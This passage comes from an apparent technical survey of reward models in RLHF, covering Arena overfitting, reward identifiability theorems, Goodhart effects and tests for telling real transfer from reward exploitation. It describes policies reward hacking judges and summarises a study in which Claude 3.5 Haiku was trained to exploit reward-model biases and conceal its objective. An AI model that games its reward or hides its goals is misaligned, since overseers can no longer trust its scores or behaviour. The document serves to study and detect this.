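Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena data helps a model more on the Arena's kind of questions than elsewhere. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with different shares of Arena data in the training mixture. Win rates on Arena Hard are against Llama-3.1-8B, and MMLU is a broad set of exam questions:

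| Share of Arena data, % | Arena Hard win rate, % | MMLU accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The model's win rate on Arena Hard more than doubled, while its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed about the same or fell slightly. Singh and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the Arena. But the Arena data might have made the model better at answering users' questions without teaching it more facts, and MMLU wouldn't measure that. LMArena pointed out that a language model judges Arena Hard, so the result doesn't show a gain in human votes. A better test of whether the answers improved would have been to have a panel of experts check them without a time limit.

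Because of the dispute, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release. Under its *Leaderboard Policy*, it marks a model's score as provisional if the developer tested more than ten versions in parallel before release. In its response to Singh and colleagues, LMArena said the label would stay until the model had received 2,000 new votes. These votes can correct a score that was high by luck, but not one that is high because voters consistently overrate the model's answers.

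## Why an accurate reward can still mislead a policy

*R-Align* trained the same policy with two judges that had similar benchmark scores. The policy kept improving under one judge and collapsed under the other. Mathematical work on rewards helps explain how this can happen. Comparisons leave parts of a reward undetermined, optimisation amplifies any remaining errors, and the way a model computes its reward affects how it handles new wording.

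### What comparisons leave undetermined

The Bradley-Terry loss leaves each prompt's zero point undetermined, which is harmless when developers compare only answers to the same prompt. But gaps in those comparisons can mislead the policy. Suppose raters compare two short answers to the same prompt, and two long ones, but never a short answer with a long one. Adding 10 points to the rewards of both long answers, or subtracting 10, would then fit the data equally well.

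Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, measure such gaps with a quantity called connectivity. Take any two rewards that the model could learn, and let D(y) be the difference between their scores for output y. Connectivity is the smallest value, over all such pairs of rewards, of

(average of [D(a) − D(b)]² over the compared pairs) / (variance of D over the test outputs for a prompt).

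In the example it is zero because D can be 0 for short answers and 10 for long ones. In practice, one network scores every prompt, so comparisons on other prompts may fill the gap.

Connectivity enters a lower bound on accuracy, which holds for any k above zero:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs whose true scores differ by at least k) − C / (k² × connectivity),

where C shrinks as the data grow. If 90% of pairs differ by at least k and the last term is 0.1, accuracy is at least 80%. Halving connectivity lowers the guarantee to 70%. The bound assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the network can represent their true reward. It is also a worst case, so accuracy can be much higher than the bound.

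Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested each on UltraFeedback answers, with another reward model's choices as the correct labels:

| Training data | Margin between scores | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

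SHP, which consists of votes on Reddit answers, did better than the two safety-focused datasets despite its smaller margins. But HH-RLHF was no more accurate than PKU-SafeRLHF, even though it has almost four times the connectivity, and four datasets are too few to establish a general pattern.

Raters may also not follow the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that odds multiply across comparisons. If they pick a over b 80% of the time and b over c 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1 for each pair, so under the model they would pick a over c with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. If they actually prefer c to a, a reward trained only on the first two pairs would still score a well above c. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when raters don't follow the model, training converges to the Bradley-Terry reward closest to their preferences, averaged over the pairs they compared. Different pairs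 from the same raters can therefore produce a different reward, even with unlimited data. Pukdee and colleagues also warn that the model may fit poorly when one answer is an edited version of the other, as in the pairs of vandalised and restored Wikipedia text that Askell and colleagues used.

### Using a reward in a new setting

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data when a policy takes a series of actions. If raters compare whole runs of a task and follow the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward can still credit earlier or later steps differently from the true reward, provided the differences cancel out over the run. These differences don't change which policy is best. The learned reward can also take any value on steps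 that no run could reach, which is harmless only while those steps remain unreachable.

Perfectly consistent raters reveal the order of the options but not how far apart they are. If everyone always picks a over b and b over c, scores of 3, 2 and 1 fit the data as well as scores of 100, 2 and 1. Under the first scores, b is exactly as good as a coin toss between a and c, but under the second, the coin toss is far better. Noisy raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would reveal the gaps, because they disagree less often when the difference is larger.

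Some data, such as expert demonstrations, reveal at most an action's average reward, not the reward of each possible outcome. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a good or a bad outcome, with true rewards of 1 and 0. Rewards of 11 and −10 have the same average, 0.5, so demonstrations can't distinguish them from the true rewards. If the learned rewards are 11 and −10, then in a new setting where the good outcome occurs 60% of the time, the learned average is 2.6 while the true average is 0.6. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the odds of the outcomes have changed, the learned average could be any number.

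This theorem doesn't apply directly to chat reward models, because raters see the complete answer. But comparisons still provide no information about outputs that never appear in them. For instance, Scientific Judge's comparisons of published papers didn't determine how it should score a proposal with invented results.

### When one reward can safely replace another

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a pair of rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either always or never clean each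 room.

The proxy stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the attic earns 1 point on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time earns 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary their probabilities even slightly, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them scores all policies equally.

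The simplest version of the proof uses mixtures of policies. If two rewards never conflict, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Under each reward, every other policy has the same value as some mixture of those two. Suppose a policy matches a mixture with 40% of the best policy under the first reward and 60% under the second. A mixture with 50% scores higher than that policy under the first reward and lower under the second, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never conflict.

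Language models choose words by probability, so almost any learned reward is hackable in this sense. But the theorem proves only that a bad change of policy exists, and the paper stresses that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the theorem doesn't establish whether the trained policy does good or harm.

### A reward that misranks one pair in 500

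The harm from a small reward error depends on how far the policy moves from its starting point. Suppose the starting policy writes three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers make up 89.9% and have a quality of 0, good ones make up 10% and have a quality of 1, and flawed ones make up 0.1% and have a quality of −2. The reward scores the first two kinds correctly but gives flawed answers a 3. It misranks only 0.2% of random pairs, and its scores correlate with quality at 0.87.

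The reward's average error on the starting policy's answers is 0.005. If training makes no answer more than C times as probable as it was before, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most C × 0.005. For a policy that writes only flawed answers, C is 1,000 and the average error is 5.

The same reasoning limits regret, the difference in quality between the best available policy and the one that scores highest on the reward. Suppose neither policy makes any answer more than C times as probable as it was in the training data. Then the reward can underrate the best policy by at most C times its average error on that data, and overrate the highest-scoring policy by at most the same amount. Regret is therefore at most 2C times that error, so a low error on training data guarantees low regret only when C is small.

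*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for policy transfer. Suppose training reaches the optimum for reward r with a KL penalty of strength β. The change in any other measure m is then

change in m = covariance of m and w, where w = e^(r/β) / (average of e^(r/β)),

with the covariance and the average taken over the starting policy's outputs. Here w is the factor by which training multiplies each output's probability. Applied to the three kinds of answer, the formula gives:

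| β | Good answers, % | Flawed answers, % | Change in reward | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 0.4 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| 1 | 23 | 1.7 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 20 | +0.85 | −0.13 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 96 | +2.82 | −1.99 |

The decline is abrupt because the effect of an error grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

In principle, developers could use the formula to predict policy transfer before training. But a sample of 500 answers would contain no flawed ones 61% of the time, and the prediction would then be far too optimistic. Actual training also falls short of the optimum. In the paper's experiments, best-of-n came close, but PPO, GRPO and DPO did not.

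### Proxies that correlate only at the start

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define hacking more narrowly. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and optimising the proxy must leave the true reward lower than at the start. By this definition, training at β = 0.5 in the table above counts as hacking, but training at β = 1 does not. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the definition as less strict than the one based on hackable pairs.

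In one of their cases, a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes when people drive as usual. But self-driving cars trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)].

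Each gain is measured in standard deviations under the starting policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the new policy's outputs, minus 1. For the three kinds of answer, the bound guarantees that quality rises by at least 0.08 at β = 1, and it actually rises by 0.10. At β = 0.5, the bound allows quality to fall by up to 0.13, and it falls by almost exactly that much.

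Using the bound requires estimating ρ, and rare errors can also distort that estimate. In a sample without flawed answers, the reward would match quality perfectly, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the bound would wrongly imply that the whole gain in reward was real.

The example also shows why KL divergence can be a poor measure of risk. At β = 0.5, the KL divergence is only 1.2 but χ² is about 40. Best-of-8 also has a KL divergence of at most 1.2, yet it raises quality by 0.45, because it can't make any answer more than 8 times as probable.

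Laidlaw and colleagues therefore recommend penalising χ² instead. They tested this on a language model, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The true reward started at 16.37 and fell to 9.16 without a penalty. It reached 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a χ² penalty, a difference smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty. They used the true reward to choose the best strength for each penalty, which developers normally can't do. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains the policy against every proxy that correlates well enough with the true reward.

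### Extreme errors and a KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose a share 1/t³ of the reference policy's outputs score above t. If the trained policy produces outputs scoring above 100 one time in a hundred, its average reward rises by at least 1, at a KL divergence of 0.08. If it produces outputs scoring above 1,000 one time in a thousand, the average reward also rises by at least 1, but the divergence is 0.013. As t grows, the divergence needed for this gain approaches zero. If the share were e^(−t) instead, the divergence would stay close to 1.

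When the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its starting point. The true quality of its outputs barely changes if that quality is not also heavy-tailed. The theorem proves only that such policies exist, so training may not find them, and they cannot exist if the reward is bounded.

The opposite result holds when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Weakening the penalty then raises quality without limit, if quality has no upper bound. Kwa and colleagues found that an open reward model's scores for a chat model's outputs were roughly normally distributed, and so light-tailed. Yet Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall under strong optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because real errors depend on quality.

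A reward can mislead a policy even if its errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is wrong only for outputs with quality between −1 and 1. If those errors are large enough, almost all of the highest scores go to these middling outputs. Average quality then can't rise above 1, however strong the selection is.

### Errors that training never reaches

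Most of these theorems describe an optimal policy, or show only that some policy exists, and training may never reach it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a reward is wrong only on outputs that are rare enough at the start, training for a fixed time gives almost the same policy as the true reward would. How rare they must be depends exponentially on the length of training, so an error harmless in a short run may matter in a longer one. This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exposure predicts when exploitation begins.

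Some reward errors even help training. Suppose 10% of a policy's answers are mediocre and worth 0.5, 0.1% are excellent and worth 1, and the rest are worth 0, so the average reward is 0.051. In the simplest version of the theory, training strengthens an answer at a rate equal to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Training therefore initially strengthens the mediocre answer 47 times as fast as the excellent one, and the policy can then get stuck on mediocre answers for a long time. A reward that wrongly scored mediocre answers 0 would avoid this.

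The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a much simpler policy than a language model. But they suggest why accuracy, which counts all misranked pairs equally, predicts training results so imperfectly. Shang and colleagues weighted each mistake by how much it was expected to harm the starting policy's training. This usually improved the correlation with RLHF results, although the correlation was still sometimes weak.

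### Rewards read from a policy's own probabilities

The DPO policy in *RMGAP* was a worse judge than an ordinary reward model built on the same base. Its implicit reward is a constant times log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), where π is the trained policy's probability for the answer and π_ref is the original model's. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards with explicit ones, which come from a separate output added to the network.

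An explicit reward depends on the network's internal representation of the whole answer, so training that raises the score of "Yes" also tends to raise the score of "Certainly" if the network represents the two similarly. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular words, so making "Yes" more probable can make "Certainly" less probable, because either word could fill the same position in the answer.

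Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-word answers and fixed internal representations. On words absent from training, the implicit reward is right exactly 50% of the time, while the explicit reward can be right every time if the representations are well organised. In an experiment with longer answers, they trained both kinds of reward to prefer agreement to disagreement. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit rewards were right 100% of the time and the implicit ones about 2%.

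Tests on ordinary preference data were less one-sided. These are average accuracies for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit, % | Implicit, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics answers | 97.1 | 97.2 |
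| Mathematics | Mathematics answers in a different style | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

Implicit rewards did worse when the wording changed, as the theory predicts, but did as well or better when the subject changed. The theory doesn't explain the 10-point advantage implicit rewards had on mathematics and code after training on chat.

Razin and colleagues also reject the common explanation that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. They trained one to recognise routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. It was right 99.3% of the time on new graphs, but the same model couldn't produce a single valid route.

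### Conditions that favour transfer

Transfer is more likely when the comparisons include the kinds of output the trained policy produces. In the example with three kinds of answer, about 20 of 10,000 random pairs from the starting policy contain one flawed answer, compared with about 330 of 10,000 from the policy trained at β = 1. Retraining the reward on the new pairs therefore provides much more evidence about the reward's error, provided raters notice the flaw.

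Limiting how much more probable any output can become also helps. Under best-of-8, the reward's average error in that example can't exceed 0.04, whatever form the error takes. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee such a limit, although a strong one may be enough in practice.

No theorem here shows that what raters prefer is what developers want. With enough well-chosen comparisons, a reward can match raters' preferences, including their mistakes. Voters on a mathematics forum can often check an answer, which may be why WorldPM learned something about correctness from their votes.

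## Which tests separate transfer from exploitation

How strongly each of the eight cases supports transfer depends mostly on who checked the results, and on whether that checker could make the same mistakes as the training judge:

| Source of the reward | Tested on | Checked by | Could the checker share the judge's blind spots? | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on forum answers | Correctness and the preferences of AI users | Answer keys, AI judges, Arena votes | Unlikely for answer keys, likely for AI judges | The scorer transfers to correctness. Policies improve on general tasks but hardly at all on mathematics |
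| Comparisons of helpfulness or harmlessness | The other objective, and harmless questions | Held-out reward models, crowdworkers | Yes, especially when most test prompts are harmful | A reward for one objective fails where the two conflict. Mixed data largely fixes the scorer |
| Citations | Peer review, online attention, new research ideas | Review records for the scorer, three language models for the policy | Yes for the policy, since the evaluators also predicted citations | Some scorer transfer. Policy transfer is unproven |
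| Choices between images, and object detection | Other image metrics | Other rewards, AI judges, small groups of people | Yes, since several of them miss distorted objects | Transfer to closely related qualities, alongside exploitation |
| A stronger model's verdicts | New prompts | The stronger model and another AI judge | Yes, and with reasoning judges they did | Exploitation, which the stronger model detected only when the small judge didn't imitate its reasoning |
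| Rubrics marked by a model | The same rubrics, overall quality, physicians' criteria | Three frontier models, other AI judges | Partly, and a shared rubric has the same omissions | Better scores on listed criteria, often with worse medical answers |
| A model's verdicts on mathematics answers | True answers | Answer key | No | Exploitation, with little or no gain for small policies and a temporary gain for a larger one |
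| People's approval | News summaries, correctness, user satisfaction | Trained raters, hurried evaluators, users, answer keys | Yes, unless there is an answer key | Transfer where people can judge the output, exploitation where they can't |

Without an answer key, other tests can still rule out particular explanations for a gain, and some are much cheaper.

### Accuracy on fixed comparisons

This test requires the fewest resources. It can rule out a reward that has learned nothing relevant, but it only roughly predicts the results of training.

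*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, which introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark, provides the most direct evidence from human voters. The paper used nine reward models to choose training pairs from the same 128,000 answers, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes comparing the resulting policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models. The policies' Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model scored 1178. Four of the nine reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, produced no measurable improvement.

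The benchmark's best predictor of these scores was accuracy on earlier Arena votes, with a correlation of 0.77. With only nine policies, the 95% interval is roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The developers also compared many measures on the same nine policies, which makes the best one look better than it is. Arena voters supplied both the test pairs and the final scores, so any bias they have would raise the correlation. When the developers corrected the scores for style, accuracy on human votes became slightly less predictive, while accuracy on questions with known answers predicted the scores as well as before.

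Frick, Li and colleagues report in *Preference Proxy Evaluations* that how well a reward ranked 20 language models had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy it trained. They suggest using that measure to choose a judge for comparing models, and accuracy on individual pairs to choose a reward for training.

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the results correlated with RewardBench 2 scores at 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all produced policies that averaged about 60, as long as they suited the policy. RewardBench 2 scores could therefore identify poor reward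 models but not distinguish decent ones from good ones.

Some high-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy, because they were trained from a differently fine-tuned version of the policy's base model. Malik and colleagues also reported each policy's best checkpoint, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would look as good as one that kept improving.

A reward can also agree well with a reference overall and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Arena prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47. Landesberg then measured how much of the possible improvement its choices achieved:

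recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Recovery was only 21%. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The two results differ because some prompts get better answers from every model. About 74% of the variance in the judge's scores, and 81% in the reference scores, was between prompts. Based on these figures, differences between answers to the same prompt contribute only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. Best-of-n uses only those differences, and so does GRPO, although Landesberg didn't test training.

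Easy comparisons can make a judge look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each set, the correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67%, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four. Ties were also a problem, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and scored both answers the same in two thirds of pairs. When it compared two answers directly, recovery in best-of-2 rose from 21% to 61%. But direct comparison did worse than scoring in a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for its extra cost.

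Pairs of answers on which reward models disagree make a harder test. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao et al., 2026) compared ten reward models two at a time. For each two models, the study used the ten answer pairs on which their preferences differed most, and Claude Sonnet 4 decided which answer in each pair was better. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led on RewardBench 2 came last, agreeing with Claude on 24.9% of its pairs. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters agreed on 91.6%.

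A rate of 24.9% doesn't mean that the model is usually wrong, because the method selects pairs on which the two rewards generally disagree. When one is right the other is wrong, so the average over all ten models is about 50%. The ranking also depends on one language model's verdicts, and the method misses pairs on which the reward models make the same mistake.

### A second judge

A second judge can expose errors that only the training judge makes, but not errors they share. It can also fail when their errors differ. The two-judge model assumed that the held-out judge's own error averages zero, and an experiment at Anthropic suggests how a policy could break that assumption. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents describing 52 fictional biases of reward models. According to one document, reward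 models favour recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, using example responses and a simulated reward that had only those 47.

The model also began to exploit the other five biases, although the second stage had not rewarded this. Two other ways of dividing the biases gave similar results. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias of reward models, the model sometimes exploited that too, and did so more often than when the article attributed the bias to someone else, such as mathematicians. A model not trained on the invented documents showed much less of this behaviour, so the information about reward models in those documents was evidently important. Anthropic has since published a replication that also reports generalisation to untrained biases.

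A held-out judge with only the five untrained biases would therefore have scored the policy higher after training, even though the two judges shared no biases. Marks and colleagues gave the model explicit descriptions of every bias, which makes exploiting untrained biases easier than in ordinary training. However, many published papers describe judges' preference for long or flattering answers, and language models may well have been trained on those papers. Nobody has shown that this makes ordinary policies exploit judges they weren't trained on, but a second judge is safest when its weaknesses aren't publicly known.

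### A mixed panel

A panel of models from different developers guards against errors peculiar to one model, especially if its verdicts must be unanimous, as in Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate. Errors that its members share can still get through, and statistical corrections for them have had mixed results. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which a correction did better than majority voting on most benchmarks, and another in which correction closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Neither study involved training a policy. Disagreement within a panel is still useful for choosing which outputs experts should read, as long as they also read some that the panel agrees on.

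### A judge with different instructions

Changing the judge's instructions tests whether a gain depends on a particular definition of quality. In the rubric study, removing the rubric reversed the panel's preference in medicine, which suggests that the rubric left out something important.

The new instructions have their own biases, so one reversal doesn't show which verdict is right. Writing several sets of instructions before training and reporting them all is more informative. Changing the instructions can also leave the judge's underlying weaknesses in place, as it did with gpt-oss-120b.

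Another test is to rephrase the outputs while keeping the instructions the same. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. After GRPO training, 43% of the policy's gain in reward disappeared when the researchers rephrased its responses. If the rephrasing preserves the meaning, the lost part of the gain came from the wording. The remaining 57% could still come partly from the reward model's errors about substance.

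### Control rewards

A held-out metric can rise even when the reward has captured nothing and the judge has no errors to exploit, because almost any training would improve the policy. To test for this, researchers repeat the training with a control reward that lacks the information the original reward is meant to capture.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, give the most striking example. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on five rewards and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems:

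| What earned a reward | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| The true answer | +29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Nothing in particular (a coin toss) | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | +13.8 |

These gains were measured against an answer key, so the policy hadn't fooled a judge. But a coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the random reward can't have taught the model any. Models from other families, including Llama and OLMo, mostly improved little under random or wrong rewards, and some got worse.

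Part of the 21.4-point gain seems to come from training strengthening a habit the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it did this and 28.0% when it didn't. Under random and wrong rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more. If each kind of answer stayed as accurate as before, raising the share to 90% would add about 8 points to overall accuracy, and raising it to 100% would add 11.5. The habit alone therefore doesn't account for the whole gain.

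Shao and colleagues argue in their revised paper that GRPO's cap on each update favours outputs that were already probable, even when the rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that under random rewards the cap mainly changes how concentrated the policy's probabilities are. That would fit the sampling effect Wang found.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) links the Qwen gains to another possible cause, memorised test data. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found that rewarding true answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

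The starting score may also have been too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including this one, with official or standardised results for the same models and found discrepancies. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model with a good prompt.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to measure what a model can already do. An OLMo-2 model trained on strings of random tokens gave sharply different results depending on whether the training prompts included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The prompt can thus elicit useful behavior even when neither the question nor the reward contains information about the answer.

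A claim of transfer depends on the gain over the control. On MATH-500, rewarding correct answers raised scores by 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Tong and colleagues' untrained judge allows the same comparison for citations. These comparisons assume that the same metric is valid for both policies. If an AI judge scores both, the remaining difference may still come from exploitation.

A control with true answers, like Wang's, instead shows whether the training recipe could have improved the policy at all.

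### Expert reading

Reading outputs can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, such as the refusals in Liu and colleagues' study. A sample of 100 outputs has over a 99% chance of including at least one example of a fault that occurs in 5% of outputs, but only about a 10% chance if the fault occurs in 0.1%.

Readers also need enough time and evidence, which the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' reading task lacked. It helps if experts read outputs from several training stages in random order, without knowing which stage each came from, and can run code or look up sources.

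Outputs alone may not reveal why a policy behaves as it does. Marks and colleagues had four teams investigate a model without telling them how it was trained. Three teams had access to the training data and found the cause of its behaviour after 1.5, 10 and 31 researcher-hours. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, had identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours after more than 70 hours and hadn't found the cause. This was a hard case because Marks and colleagues had trained the model to conceal its objective. The other teams also had an unusual advantage, since the data they could search included the documents that explained the behaviour.

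### True answers and later outcomes

Comparing outputs with true answers is the strongest check because the result doesn't depend on how convincing an output is. But the program that makes the comparison can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key. A policy could therefore gain many points by learning the format a checker accepts. Software tests more often make the opposite mistake of accepting incorrect programs. In another study they cite, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Formal proofs are safer, but a proof checker only establishes that the formal statement is true, and someone may have translated the original problem incorrectly.

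An answer key also covers only part of what people want. A correct final number doesn't show that the explanation is clear, and a program that passes its tests may be hard to maintain.

When there is no answer key, later outcomes can serve as the test, because a policy can't improve them merely by sounding better. For instance, researchers can carry out an idea, or a company can record whether a customer's problem returns. Outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so studies that use them tend to be small. Other influences also make outcomes noisy, so random assignment matters.

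### Inspecting the reward itself

All these tests examine outputs. Developers can also look for errors in the reward before a policy finds them.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, an OpenAI method that turns a reward model into a readable rubric. A language model proposes rubrics, and a separate judge uses each one to compare pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then rewards rubrics that bring the judge's preferences closer to the reward model's.

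ARGO was applied to two reward models, one trained on preferences from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and one on preferences from experts who knew OpenAI's policies. The rubric for the first put usable content, such as code or lists, above accuracy, calling it "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favoured a confident tone and accepting the user's premise. The expert rubric emphasised following instructions, accuracy and short refusals. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so the contrast doesn't come only from their tastes. A rubric for a third reward model, which scored web pages, put visual appeal above whether the page worked. In one example, that model gave the higher score to a page with broken buttons.

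These rubrics can be used to design specific tests, such as checking whether the reward model scores a confident wrong answer above a cautious correct one. But the rubrics are approximate. They matched the preference of the ordinary users' reward model on about 76% of new pairs, and the other 24% could include a serious blind spot. ARGO also learns from existing answers, so it may miss faults that become common only after training. Sodhi and colleagues haven't tested whether editing a rubric and training on it produces a better policy.

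A more adversarial test searches for text that the judge wrongly accepts. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers searched the judges' own output distributions, found tokens that the judges wrongly accepted, and fine-tuned the judges to reject them. Across ten GRPO runs, this reduced the average number of wrongly accepted outputs from 655 to 42 and prevented every collapse that had occurred with the original judges. A new search still found tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9 to 31% of the time. Even a search that finds nothing doesn't show that a judge has no blind spots. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure also accounts for how often the policy produces each wrongly accepted pattern, which helps to decide which patterns to fix first.

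### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a software company trains a reward model on customers' ratings of support replies, uses it to train a policy, and claims that the policy now solves more technical problems. Customers may rate a reply before trying its advice, so the reward model could favour replies that only sound helpful.

The company needs an outcome that doesn't depend on ratings. It reproduces 4,800 faults on virtual machines, has a script carry out each reply's instructions, and records whether the fault disappears. It keeps these faults out of training and includes many that appeared after the policy's original training data ended. Before training, it decides which comparison will settle the claim and at which step training will stop, so that it can't later choose the checkpoint with the best results.

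The first test is best-of-16 sampling, which takes little compute. The policy generates 16 replies to each prompt, and the learned reward picks one. Suppose a random reply fixes 50% of faults, a perfect choice among the 16 would fix 80%, and the reward's choice fixes 59%. The reward then recovers 9 of the 30 percentage points available, or 30%, so it contains some relevant information, and a training run seems worthwhile.

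The company then trains four copies of the policy with the same prompts, algorithm and number of steps. One uses the customer-ratings reward. The others use random rewards, an untrained language-model judge, and whether the reply fixed the fault on a separate set of virtual machines. A panel of models also marks each test reply as likely to work or not. Suppose the results are:

| Training reward | Faults fixed, % | Replies the panel marks as likely to work, % |
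|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50 | 60 |
| Random | 54 | 62 |
| Untrained judge | 56 | 72 |
| Customer ratings | 60 | 76 |
| Whether the fault disappeared | 68 | 71 |

The ratings-trained policy fixes 10 points more faults than the starting policy. Random rewards account for 4 of those points and the untrained judge for another 2, which leaves 4 for the customers' ratings. With 4,800 faults, the standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so chance in the test is unlikely to explain it. Training also varies from run to run, so the company repeats all four runs at least three times, and again with a policy from another model family.

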